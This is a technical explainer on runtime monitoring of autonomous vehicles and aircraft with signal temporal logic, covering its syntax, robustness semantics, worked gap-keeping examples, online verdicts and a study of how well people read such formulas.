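# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems with signal temporal logic: predicates over state variables and their limits

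## What does a runtime monitor do, and what does it need to know?

Runtime monitoring automatically checks a system, such as a program, chip, drone or car, against a precisely stated rule while the system operates. The monitor is additional software or hardware that reads a record of the system's behaviour and reports whether the system has followed the rule. Researchers also call the field runtime verification, but they disagree on whether the two names mean the same thing. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, some take monitoring to imply interaction with the system and verification to be passive.

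Simple monitors are much older than the theory. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler cites dashboard indicators for speed, temperature and fuel, and newer devices that warn a driver who comes too close to another car or fire the airbag when they detect a collision. Computer scientists added a formal language for writing the rule a monitor checks, and procedures that automatically generate the monitor from that rule.

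### A car that must keep its distance

Suppose a car has to obey this rule: whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 20 metres, it must return to at least 20 metres within 3 seconds.

The *state* consists of the physical facts that matter to the rule, here the positions and speeds of the two vehicles. A *state variable* is one number in the state, such as the gap. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera image of the road. An observation may leave out the fact that matters, which is easy to overlook because a good distance sensor's readings nearly match the state. Bollig (2026) gives a minimal example in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, in which a system emits the same visible signal at every step, whether or not a hidden error has occurred. Someone who sees only that signal can never tell whether the error has occurred, however long they watch.

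A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states or observations over time. If the car records its gap once a second, starting at second 0, the trace might be 26, 23, 19, 17, 18, 21 metres. A *predicate* is a condition that is true or false at one moment. Along this trace, the predicate "the gap is at least 20 metres" is true, true, false, false, false, true. The *specification* is the whole rule in formal notation, including the part about 3 seconds, which a monitor can't check from a single moment.

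Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a *verdict*, and they argue that two possible verdicts are too few. In the car example, the gap drops to 19 metres at second 2, so the car has until second 5 to recover. At second 4 it has not recovered, but it has not broken the rule either, so the only correct verdict is "not yet decided". At second 5 the gap is 21 metres and the car has met the deadline. Had the gap been 19.5 metres, the monitor would have reported a violation at that moment, and nothing the car did later could have changed that verdict.

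A monitor for an open-ended rule can report a violation but can never give a final verdict of "satisfied", because the gap may shrink again as long as the drive continues. If the rule covers only the first minute of the drive, the monitor can report success once that minute and any 3-second deadline still open at its end have passed.

### Testing, model checking and monitoring

A runtime monitor checks whether a system keeps a rule during one actual execution. Engineers usually test the system before release, running it on a finite set of inputs and comparing each output with what they expect. In model checking, an algorithm takes a mathematical model of the system, typically one with finitely many states, and establishes whether every execution of that model keeps the rule.

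Leucker and Schallhart describe the difference between model checking and monitoring in terms of sets. A rule defines a set of permitted traces. Model checking must establish that every trace the model can produce is in that set, while a monitor only checks whether one given trace is. Checking membership is often much easier. For nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way of representing such sets, deciding inclusion is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Deciding membership is NLOGSPACE-complete, so a nondeterministic machine needs only logarithmic memory. In practice, the large number of states in a realistic model also causes memory problems for model checkers. Monitoring a single run rarely does, provided the monitor needs to store only a limited stretch of the past.

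A monitor also doesn't need a model of the system. Maler observes that it works on any black box that produces traces, whether a simulator or a real machine. This matters a lot for physical systems. According to Maler, formal verification requires a very faithful model, requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough to analyse. He thinks the first two conditions hold together only for some hardware and software components, since a model of anything physical is only a useful approximation. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues treat the networks that future aircraft will use to perceive their surroundings as black boxes, and recommend monitoring partly for that reason.

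A monitor checks only the executions that occur, so its verdict on an hour of driving on a dry motorway does not extend to the same car on a wet one. Maler and Ničković acknowledge in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* that monitoring catches faults but does not guarantee that the system is fully correct. *Runtime Monitoring*, a guidance page from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), likewise cautions engineers against basing their confidence in a system on individual traces alone.

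Leaving the monitor in the finished product partly answers the objection. Leucker and Schallhart call this "testing forever" and regard it as complete in a certain sense, because the monitor checks every execution that actually takes place. But a violation on the road has already happened by the time the monitor reports it, whereas a failed laboratory test only takes up an engineer's time. Monitoring therefore works best alongside other methods. For example, a proof of correctness often assumes something about the environment, and a monitor can check during operation whether that assumption still holds.

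An *offline* monitor reads a finished recording and can go through it in any order. An *online* monitor runs during operation and reads the trace as it grows. It has to keep up with the trace while using little enough memory and computing time that it does not disturb the system.

### From the world to the verdict

Every monitor of this kind relies on a chain that begins outside the computer. The table follows the car along it at second 2.

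| Stage | In the car |
|---|---|
| World | The true gap is 19 metres. |
| Sensor | A radar or camera delivers an observation of the road. |
| State estimate | Software computes a gap from the observation, say 19.2 metres. |
| Predicate | "The gap is at least 20 metres" comes out false. |
| Temporal formula | The monitor combines this value with the values at other moments, as the 3-second rule prescribes. |
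| Verdict | Not yet decided. |

The logic covers the last two stages. Given the truth value of each predicate at each moment, its definitions determine the value of the formula, and a monitoring program can be proved to compute that value correctly. The user of the monitor has to assume that the earlier stages are also right, meaning that the sensor picked up the vehicle ahead, that the estimate is close to the true gap, and that "at least 20 metres" is a sensible rendering of "a safe distance". If the software estimates 22 metres when the true gap is 17, the predicate comes out true and the monitor misses the problem, even though every step the logic covers was carried out without error.

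Practical guidance on monitoring treats this dependence as a requirement on the system. Maler writes that engineers must instrument a program so that it exports the values of the variables in the rule as they change. AIT asks for an observable interface that contains every signal to which the formal requirements refer. Its example, an automated valet-parking system, has an extensive interface that includes the positions, speeds and directions of the other moving objects and the car's own position, speed and turning angle. Schirmer and colleagues point to a preprocessing step that turns sensor or control values into true-or-false propositions before the temporal logic is applied.

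For many machines the requirement is easy to meet. Schirmer and colleagues describe the monitoring of NASA's SwiftUAS, an experimental electric aircraft. One of its flight rules requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. The state variable in that rule is altitude, which an altimeter measures almost directly, so the upper half of the chain consists of one well-understood instrument.

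The verdict itself can also reflect the uncertainty. Bollig's monitor outputs "true" only if the rule holds on every execution compatible with the observations so far, "false" only if it fails on all of them, and otherwise leaves the question open. This definition is cautious, but it requires some account of which executions are possible, so Bollig assumes at least an abstract model of the system. That assumption gives up some of the freedom from models that made monitoring attractive.

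### Temporal logic

The formulas in the chain come from temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Logicians developed the underlying ideas in the 1950s, and by 2003 these had led to an industrial standard language for specifying hardware, a history traced in Vardi's *From Church and Prior to PSL* (2008). The decisive step towards computing was Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli was interested in programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so can't be judged by their final answer. He reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to two, invariance (a property holds throughout the execution) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later). Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of this work. It describes a trace as a sequence of discrete steps and has operators for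 "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U).

A guarantee that a car will respond "sooner or later" is weak. Pnueli noted that one might want to know whether a system will respond within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he set the question aside. Timed logics addressed it by attaching intervals to the operators, so that F[0,3] means "at some point within the next 3 time units". Koymans published metric temporal logic in 1990. The lecture slides *Signal Temporal Logic* date a close relative, metric interval temporal logic, to Alur, Feder and Henzinger in 1991; it excludes intervals consisting of a single instant. The basic propositions in these logics were still simply true or false, with no numbers inside them.

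Signal temporal logic, or STL, supplied the numbers. Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it, with analog and mixed-signal circuits as the original motivation, where the quantities of interest are voltages that vary continuously. STL keeps the timed operators and adds predicates that compare real-valued variables with constants. A typical circuit requirement from the two authors' later overview is that a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and that, within 600 time units of a trigger, it must drop below 1 and remain there for at least 300. The rule for the car has much the same shape:

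G ( gap < 20 → F[0,3] gap ≥ 20 )

Whenever the gap is below 20 metres, it must reach at least 20 metres within 3 seconds.

### What happens after an alarm

Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects violations. Leucker and Schallhart stress that it does not normally influence the program, although other techniques build on it to intervene. When a violation is detected, the monitor can alert a human operator or trigger an automatic reaction. Maler distinguishes these two cases and regards the second as one more feedback control loop. In the car, the alarm might hand control to the driver, stop the vehicle, or transfer control to a simpler program that only drives slowly and keeps a large gap.

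The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21, which Schirmer and colleagues summarise, describes the last of these options. Its architecture has a complex function that nobody can fully verify, a recovery controller with sufficient evidence of rigour, and a switch between them. A safety monitor operates the switch when it detects that the aircraft has violated a safety property. Engineers therefore no longer need to prove the complex function safe, and can concentrate on the monitor and the recovery controller. The design depends heavily on the monitor, because a false alarm diverts a working aircraft from its mission and a missed violation leaves the unverified function in control when the aircraft needs the recovery controller.

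### Perception-based systems

Unlike the SwiftUAS with its altimeter, many newer robots and vehicles operate on learned representations. A neural network compresses images, video or lidar scans into a vector of numbers, and other components choose actions from that vector, often without explicitly estimating any position or speed. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call these *perception-based systems* in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An STL monitor needs predicates over state variables, but such a system may have no number for the gap, the speed or whatever else the rule mentions. The problem is how the monitor can then determine whether a predicate is true, and how far anyone can rely on its verdict.

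## How does signal temporal logic turn numbers into a verdict?

STL's definitions assume a complete trace of exactly known states. Given such a trace, a monitor can compute a truth value and a number that measures the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the rule.

### The language

A predicate in STL has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and h is a function that returns a single number. For "the gap is at least 10 metres", h(x) is gap − 10. An upper limit reverses the sign, so "the speed is at most 30 metres per second" becomes 30 − speed ≥ 0. The function can also combine state variables, so the two-second rule for following distance becomes gap − 2 × speed ≥ 0.

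Some versions of STL allow only the simplest predicates, which compare a single variable with a constant. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for building STL monitors, allows predicates over any function of the variables.

A short grammar generates all the other formulas:

φ ::= h(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

A formula is a predicate, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "or", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time interval. The other operators are abbreviations. "φ and ψ" is short for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), and "if φ then ψ" for ¬φ ∨ ψ. "Eventually", written F[a,b] φ, stands for true U[a,b] φ. "Always", written G[a,b] φ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which means that φ never fails during the interval. Many versions of STL add past-time counterparts of the temporal operators, which suit a monitor that has to give a verdict while the system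 is still running.

### Truth values and robustness

A predicate is true at time t when h, applied to the state at t, is at least zero. "Not" and "or" have their usual meanings at time t. The temporal operators apply over intervals measured from t, so at second 4 the interval [0,2] covers seconds 4 to 6. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

The formula φ U[a,b] ψ, read "φ until ψ", is true at t if ψ is true at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ is true at every moment from t up to but not including t′. In their overview of circuit monitoring, Maler and Ničković use a slightly weaker version in which φ need not hold at t itself, so tools using different versions can return different verdicts on the same formula when φ is false at t.

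In their 2004 paper, Maler and Ničković used a fixed mapping from continuous values to true-or-false propositions. Such a mapping discards whether the gap was 10.1 metres or 50. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) show why this loss matters in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, where they plot two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One barely complies, and it breaks the rule when they add a little bounded noise.

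To fix this, they replaced truth values with real numbers. Working in metric temporal logic, they defined a predicate's value as the distance from the current state to the boundary of the set where the predicate holds, positive inside the set and negative outside. Donzé and Maler (2010) developed a real-valued semantics for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. Current STL tools use h(x) as the predicate's value, which equals the signed distance whenever h is itself a signed distance, as gap − 10 is. The value of a whole formula is called its *robustness*, which is unrelated here to the robustness of neural networks.

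| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h is at least 0 at t | the value of h at t |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true at every time in [t+a, t+b] | the minimum of φ's robustness over that interval |
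| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time in [t+a, t+b] | the maximum of φ's robustness over that interval |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ in [t+a, t+b], and φ at every time from t until just before t′ | for each t′, take the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's minimum over [t, t′); then take the maximum over all t′ |

In continuous time a signal may approach an extreme value without reaching it, so the formal definitions use infimum and supremum instead of minimum and maximum.

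For a simple "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin between the signal and its limit, and it is negative if the signal crosses the limit. Yamaguchi and colleagues show two responses of an industrial controller that must never exceed 1.1. One peaks 0.048 below the limit, so its robustness is +0.048, while the other peaks 0.198 above it and has a robustness of −0.198. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) write in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* that engineers can also use these numbers to search for faults with off-the-shelf optimisation software, which could make little use of a bare "satisfied".

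### The gap rule, worked in full

Suppose a car records gaps of 12, 9, 7, 8, 11 and 13 metres at seconds 0 to 5. With new numbers, the earlier rule requires that if the gap is below 10 metres at any second from 0 to 3, it returns to at least 10 metres within 2 seconds.

G[0,3] ( gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 )

Deshmukh and colleagues' running example is a formula of the same shape, which they describe as a common way to express a timed causal relation between two signals. In the formula used here, both halves concern the same signal. The table shows the evaluation, starting with the innermost part of the formula and working outwards.

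| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 12 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| gap ≥ 10 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| gap < 10 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | | |
| gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | | |

The row for "eventually" shows the maximum value of "gap ≥ 10" over the current second and the next two. At second 1, those values are −1, −3 and −2, so the maximum is −1. At second 2, the window includes second 4, when the gap recovers, so the maximum is 1.

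The last row is the "if … then" part. It means "the gap is not below 10, or it will be at least 10 within 2 seconds", so its value is the larger of the values for "gap ≥ 10" and "eventually". The window for "eventually" includes the current second, so the last two rows have the same values. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring that every 2-second window starting between seconds 0 and 3 contain a moment with a gap of at least 10 metres.

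"Always" takes the minimum of 2, −1, 1 and 3, so the robustness is −1. The car breaks the rule at second 1 because the gap is below 10 metres then and still below 10 two seconds later. The gap recovers at second 4, one second too late.

The size of the result is the smallest change in the gap that would have satisfied the requirement. If the gap at second 1 had been 10 metres instead of 9, the car would have fallen below the limit only at second 2 and recovered in time at second 4. The result does not reflect the smallest gap in the episode, 7 metres.

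The answer also depends on how the monitor fills in values between samples. If it draws straight lines between them and checks every instant, the worst moment is at 1.2 seconds. The gap is 8.6 metres then and again at 3.2 seconds, and smaller in between, so the robustness becomes −1.4. Deshmukh and colleagues hold each value constant until the next sample, while the monitor for a newer logic described below interpolates linearly.

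The same trace can illustrate "until". Take the rule "the gap stays at least 5 metres until it is at least 10 metres, within 4 seconds", evaluated at second 1. For each possible moment of recovery, the monitor takes the smaller of the margin above 10 metres at that moment and the smallest margin above 5 metres up to then. At second 4, the first margin is 1 and the second is 2, reached at second 2, so the result is 1. At second 5, the margins are 3 and 2, so the result is 2. Earlier moments all give negative results, so the robustness is the largest result, 2.

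### Why the sign agrees with the truth value

A formula is guaranteed to be true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a richer logic by working up from the predicates, and the same steps work for STL. The predicate h(x) ≥ 0 is true when h(x) is positive and false when it is negative. Negation reverses both the sign and the truth value. An "or" takes the larger of its two parts' robustness values. If the larger value is positive, at least one part is true, so the "or" is true. If it is negative, both values are negative, so both parts are false and so is the "or". A similar argument works for "and", which takes the smaller value. "Always" and "eventually" are "and" and "or" over many moments, and "until" combines the two, so the result holds for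 formulas of any size.

A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a formula is true. At a gap of 10 metres, "gap ≥ 10" is true and "gap < 10" is false, yet both have robustness 0. Fainekos and Pappas point out that distance alone does not determine whether a boundary point belongs to the set. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfied. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) does the same but excludes negation from its formulas, which prevents a formula and its negation from both counting as satisfied.

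### Why small errors stay small

If the value of every predicate at every moment shifts by at most e, the robustness of the whole formula also shifts by at most e.

To see why, take two numbers a and b that each move by at most e. Neither falls by more than e, so the smaller of the two new numbers is at least min(a, b) − e. The number that was smaller before rises by at most e, so the new minimum is at most min(a, b) + e. The same reasoning covers the maximum and lists of any length, and reversing a sign leaves the size of a shift unchanged. A formula only chains these operations, so it does not enlarge an error, however deeply it is nested or however long its intervals are. Mathematicians call a function with this property 1-Lipschitz. Sums do not have this property, since a total of a hundred readings, each off by half a metre, can be off by 50 metres.

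This means that small measurement errors cannot flip a monitor's verdict when the robustness is well away from zero. Suppose the car's sensor is accurate to half a metre and reports 11.6, 9.4, 7.5, 7.6, 11.3 and 12.8 metres. The inner values become 1.6, −0.6, 1.3 and 2.8, and the robustness is −0.6 instead of −1. No set of errors within half a metre could have brought it above −0.5. If the sensor could be off by 1.2 metres, it might report 10.2 at second 1, and the monitor would wrongly compute +0.2 and pass the trace. Anyone relying on the verdict therefore needs a bound on the error, which is much harder to get for a camera than for a rangefinder.

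The bound applies to errors in h, which can differ from errors in the state. An error of half a metre in the gap shifts gap − 10 by the same amount, but an error of 1 metre per second in the speed shifts gap − 2 × speed by 2 metres. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing errors. Fainekos and Pappas deliberately keep the time stamps fixed and vary only the values, so a car that recovers a hundredth of a second late and one that recovers a minute late can receive the same robustness.

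Fainekos and Pappas use the same idea to cover the time between samples. If the signal cannot change by more than the robustness value between samples, and the samples are dense enough for the rule's time intervals, a positive result on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. For example, a robustness of 1 metre would not be enough if the monitored distance can change by 3 metres between samples.

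Robustness can also understate how much disturbance a trace tolerates. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The signal could move by anything less than 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but the computed robustness is 1 because the calculation treats each range separately. The value can even be 0 for a rule that no signal can break. They prove that the computed value is exact for satisfied rules built only from "and" and "always", and that it never overstates the tolerance for any rule, so any error is on the safe side.

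### What one number leaves out

If a formula combines predicates in different units, the robustness calculation compares their margins as plain numbers. Suppose the rule is "the gap is at least 10 metres and the closing speed is at most 5 metres per second". One car has margins of 2 metres and 3 metres per second, and another has margins of 4 metres and 1 metre per second. Robustness is the smaller margin, which is 2 for the first car and 1 for the second, so the first looks safer. If speeds are in kilometres per hour, the speed margins become 10.8 and 3.6. Robustness is then 2 for the first car and 3.6 for the second, so the second looks safer.

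Changing units can change the size of the combined value but not its sign, so the true/false verdict is unaffected. Chalupa and colleagues write that the combined value has no direct physical interpretation when the quantities have different units, and that their logic inherits this problem from standard STL. They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range before comparing. This makes the numbers comparable, but the engineer who picks the ranges also decides how many metres of gap count the same as one metre per second of speed, and the logic includes no rule for making that choice.

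Minimum and maximum also discard every value but one. Under the rule "the gap is always at least 10 metres", a car that spends one second at 9 metres and a car that spends an hour there both get −1. The effect is worse when a formula contains "eventually", which keeps only the best moment in each window. If a car's gaps are 11, 5, 5, 11, 5 and 5 metres, every 2-second window contains a reading of 11. This trace therefore satisfies the rule from the worked example with robustness +1, although the car is at 5 metres two-thirds of the time. The earlier trace got −1 even though its gap never fell below 7 metres.

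Chalupa and colleagues mention extensions of STL that integrate or average over a sliding window, for instance to limit average power consumption while a certain mode is active. An average reflects how long a problem lasts, but its sign may not match the truth value of an "always" rule, because a long safe stretch can outweigh a short violation.

For rules of the form "if a request arrives, a response must follow", the robustness value may measure the request rather than the response. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider the rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within 5 time units. In one of their traces the grant falls 2 units short, yet the robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would have satisfied the rule was a slightly weaker request that never reached 3. The value therefore doesn't show how badly the system responded. Another trace scores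 +1 only because no request ever arrived. Their library also supports interface-aware STL, a variant that separates inputs from outputs. With the input held fixed, it gives −2 for the first trace and infinity for the second, which marks the rule as vacuously satisfied.

### Comparing values at different times

An STL predicate depends only on the state at a single moment. STL therefore cannot express the rule "after the car ahead brakes, the gap must return within 10 seconds to what it was before", because the rule compares the current gap with an earlier one, and that earlier value differs from one braking to the next. If the delay between the two moments is fixed, an engineer can compute a delayed copy of the signal outside the logic and treat it as another state variable. This does not work when the trace determines which moments the rule compares.

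*Signal first-order logic*, or SFO, handles such rules. Bakhirkin, Ferrère and colleagues (2018), in *The First-Order Logic of Signals*, introduced it with truth values only. SFO has variables that stand for times and for values, together with "there exists" and "for all", so a formula can name the value of a signal at one moment and use it again at another. Chalupa and colleagues added a robustness semantics and an online monitor. One of their example rules requires that after a switch turns on at time t, the signal f settles within 10 time units and then stays within 0.5 of some level for 8 units:

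∃r ∃c ∈ [0,10] ∀d ∈ [0,8]: |f(t + c + d) − r| ≤ 0.5

Evaluating the formula also finds the best level r, so r doesn't have to be specified in advance. This works because the semantics treats "there exists" as a maximum and "for all" as a minimum. In the example, the steadiest 8-unit stretch after one switching event has values between 1.75 and 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, and the signal deviates from it by at most 0.625. The robustness is therefore 0.5 − 0.625, or −0.125.

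Another extension, STL*, can freeze a signal's current value for later comparison. Chalupa and colleagues call SFO strictly more expressive than STL*, citing for the comparison *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* by Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues, which classifies the requirements engineers place on signals. STL* cannot, for example, express constraints on a signal's derivative at a single instant.

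The added power has drawbacks. Bakhirkin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every SFO formula whether any trace satisfies it, so engineers have no general way to detect a rule that contradicts itself. Whether a given trace satisfies a formula is still decidable. The online monitor also restricts how far into the future a formula can refer.

Monitoring can also be too slow. Chalupa and colleagues tested a Python prototype on simulated traces of a delivery drone among eight other drones and of a simplified F-16. For the drone, checking three rules together took 0.021 seconds per new segment of data, well within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. For the F-16, a rule about recovering altitude, which required the monitor to store 20 seconds of flight data, took 0.21 seconds per segment, and all three rules together took 0.532 seconds. They consider this too slow for control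 but fast enough for warnings. The claim about warnings seems optimistic, because a new segment arrives every 0.033 seconds and a monitor that needs 0.21 seconds for each falls steadily further behind. Plain STL can express the altitude rule, so the delay seems to come from the general-purpose algorithm and not from any comparison across time.

### Can people tell what a formula permits?

These guarantees apply to the formula as written, which may not capture what its author meant. Researchers often recommend temporal logic by saying that people can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is interpretable to people. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

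They then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements, and the participant judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose.

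On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid" and were usually right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped after finding one winning plan and did not look for losing ones.

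Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, about equally whether they were right or wrong. With so few people in that group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

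The result does not transfer directly to engineers at work. The game was new to everyone, and Siu and colleagues decline to predict performance in real validation. The task was also harder than checking one trace, because it concerned every plan a specification allows. When they reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged single traces against formulas of linear temporal logic, they found better scores, but again more trouble with traces that did not match the formula. But their specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and rules for real robots are usually longer.

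The participants' errors are dangerous in a monitor because a rule that permits too much raises no alarm when it should. Siu and colleagues propose that tools show example behaviours next to each specification, an idea still to be tested. For the gap rule, the trace 11, 5, 5, 11, 5, 5 would be a good example.

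## How does the monitor decide while the system is still running?

A monitor in a moving car often cannot yet decide whether the gap rule holds, because the rule also covers seconds that have not happened yet. The monitor can wait for the missing data, usually by using a version of the rule rewritten to refer only to past data, or it can report bounds on the final robustness in the meantime.

### Waiting, and rewriting the rule over the past

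The *formula horizon* is the length of trace that is always enough to determine a formula's value. It follows from the formula's structure. A predicate has horizon 0, "not" leaves the horizon unchanged, "and" and "or" take the larger of their two parts' horizons, and a temporal operator with the interval [a,b] adds b to the horizon of the formula it contains. For the gap rule, G[0,3] ( gap < 10 → F[0,2] gap ≥ 10 ), this gives 3 + 2 = 5 seconds. A monitor that waits for the horizon outputs nothing until second 5, when it outputs the robustness of −1.

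RTAMT, the library of Yamaguchi and colleagues, handles future operators in this way. It first translates the rule into an equivalent one about the past, a step called *pastification*, and evaluates the new rule at the end of the horizon. The past-time counterparts of "always" and "eventually" are "historically" (H) and "once" (O). Shifting every time reference in the gap rule back from second 5 gives

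H[0,3] ( O[2,2] gap < 10 → O[0,2] gap ≥ 10 )

At every moment in the last 3 seconds, if the gap was below 10 metres exactly 2 seconds earlier, it must have been at least 10 metres at some point since. This formula's value at second 5 is −1, the same as the original formula's value at second 0.

The rewriting lets the monitor compute a value at every step from a limited stretch of recent data, but it does not make information arrive any sooner. Chalupa and colleagues prove that the output of their past-time monitor at time t depends only on the signal between t − h and t, where h is the formula's backward horizon.

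The delay is often shorter than the full horizon. An engineer can drop the outer "always" and evaluate the rest of the rule every second, with a delay of only 2 seconds. The result turns negative at second 3, when the car has used up the time allowed for the gap at second 1. The monitor must wait until second 5 only for a verdict on the whole period from 0 to 3.

A monitor can check a rule about only the present state without waiting. Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros, in *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, used RTAMT to monitor an adaptive cruise controller in the CARLA driving simulator. Their main rule requires the gap to the car ahead to exceed a safe distance, which they compute at each step from both cars' speeds and assumed limits on acceleration and braking. With one tuning of the controller, the car broke the rule for more than 300 steps of 0.05 seconds while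 it waited at a traffic light. With another, it broke the rule slightly and recovered quickly. The simulator stops its clock while the monitor computes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor could keep up with a real car.

Comparing the order of alarms can also mislead when monitors have different delays. Yamaguchi and colleagues monitored a simulated household robot with one rule against collisions and separate rules for its perception, planner and controller. After they sabotaged the planner, the robot hit a desk, and the planner's rule failed before the collision rule did, which suggested that the planner was the likely cause. Both of these rules react immediately, but the perception rule tolerates an error until it has lasted 5 seconds. If a perception error caused a collision within that time, the perception alarm would come after the collision.

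### Bounds on the final value

Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a monitor that outputs a *robust satisfaction interval*, which runs from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation of the trace so far could produce. The system has certainly broken the rule if the upper end is negative, and has certainly satisfied it if the lower end is positive. Otherwise, the monitor cannot yet decide.

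To compute the interval, the monitor allows each future predicate value to lie anywhere in its possible range. If the gap always lies between 0 and 50 metres, the margin gap − 10 lies between −10 and 40 at every future second. The monitor applies the usual minimum and maximum separately to the lower ends and the upper ends. For a negation, it reverses both signs and swaps the ends.

The table shows the state of the gap rule as the readings of 12, 9, 7, 8, 11 and 13 metres arrive. The middle columns show the best margin in each 2-second window, and the last column shows the minimum of those margins, taken separately for the lower and upper ends.

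| After second | Window 0–2 | Window 1–3 | Window 2–4 | Window 3–5 | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 40] |
| 1 | [2, 40] | [−1, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 40] |
| 2 | 2 | [−1, 40] | [−3, 40] | [−10, 40] | [−10, 2] |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | [−2, 40] | [−2, 40] | [−2, −1] |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | [1, 40] | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

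After second 2 the first window is complete. Its value is 2, so the robustness can be at most 2. After second 3 the window from 1 to 3 is complete, with a value of −1. The interval is now [−2, −1], so the monitor can report a certain violation two seconds before the horizon ends. One second later it has the exact robustness.

Without the assumed range of 0 to 50 metres, the interval after second 2 would have no lower end, but the interval after second 3 would still be [−2, −1]. The calculation ignores how cars move, so after second 2, when the gap is 7 metres, the upper end still allows for a jump to 50 metres within a second. Methods that forecast the trace can exclude such continuations, but they rely on the forecast.

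This calculation yields the exact interval for the gap rule but not for every formula, contrary to what Deshmukh and colleagues state. One exception is "the gap is at least 10 metres or below 10 metres" at some future second. One half is always true, so the robustness can't be negative. But the calculation combines the intervals for the two halves, [−10, 40] and [−40, 10], as if the halves could vary independently, and returns [−10, 40] instead of the correct [0, 40]. Such an interval still contains every possible value, so a definite verdict is never wrong, but it may come later than it would with the exact interval.

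A monitor can also give early verdicts without margins. In *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026) generate monitors that output true, false or unknown at every tick of a program's clock. In one test, a car follows another that brakes to a stop, and each tick lasts half a second. The rule G[2,6] F[1,4] gap ≥ 6 requires that, for each tick from 2 to 6, the gap is at least 6 metres at some tick 1 to 4 ticks later. The rule's horizon is 10 ticks, but the monitor output "true" at tick 7 because F ("eventually") needs only one suitable tick and the gap was safe throughout.

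Early verdicts matter most when something acts on them. Kenwright and colleagues cite Ulus, who restricts his monitors to past-time rules because a delayed verdict may reach a controller too late to be useful.

### How the algorithm avoids repeating work

A simple online monitor could recompute the whole table each time a reading arrives, but the computation and storage would grow with the length of the trace. Deshmukh and colleagues instead store intermediate results in the formula's syntax tree, which has one node for each operator and predicate. The tree for the gap rule has "always" at the top and, below it, an "or" that represents the "if … then". One branch of the "or" leads to the predicate on the current gap, and the other leads to "eventually", which has a second copy of the predicate below it.

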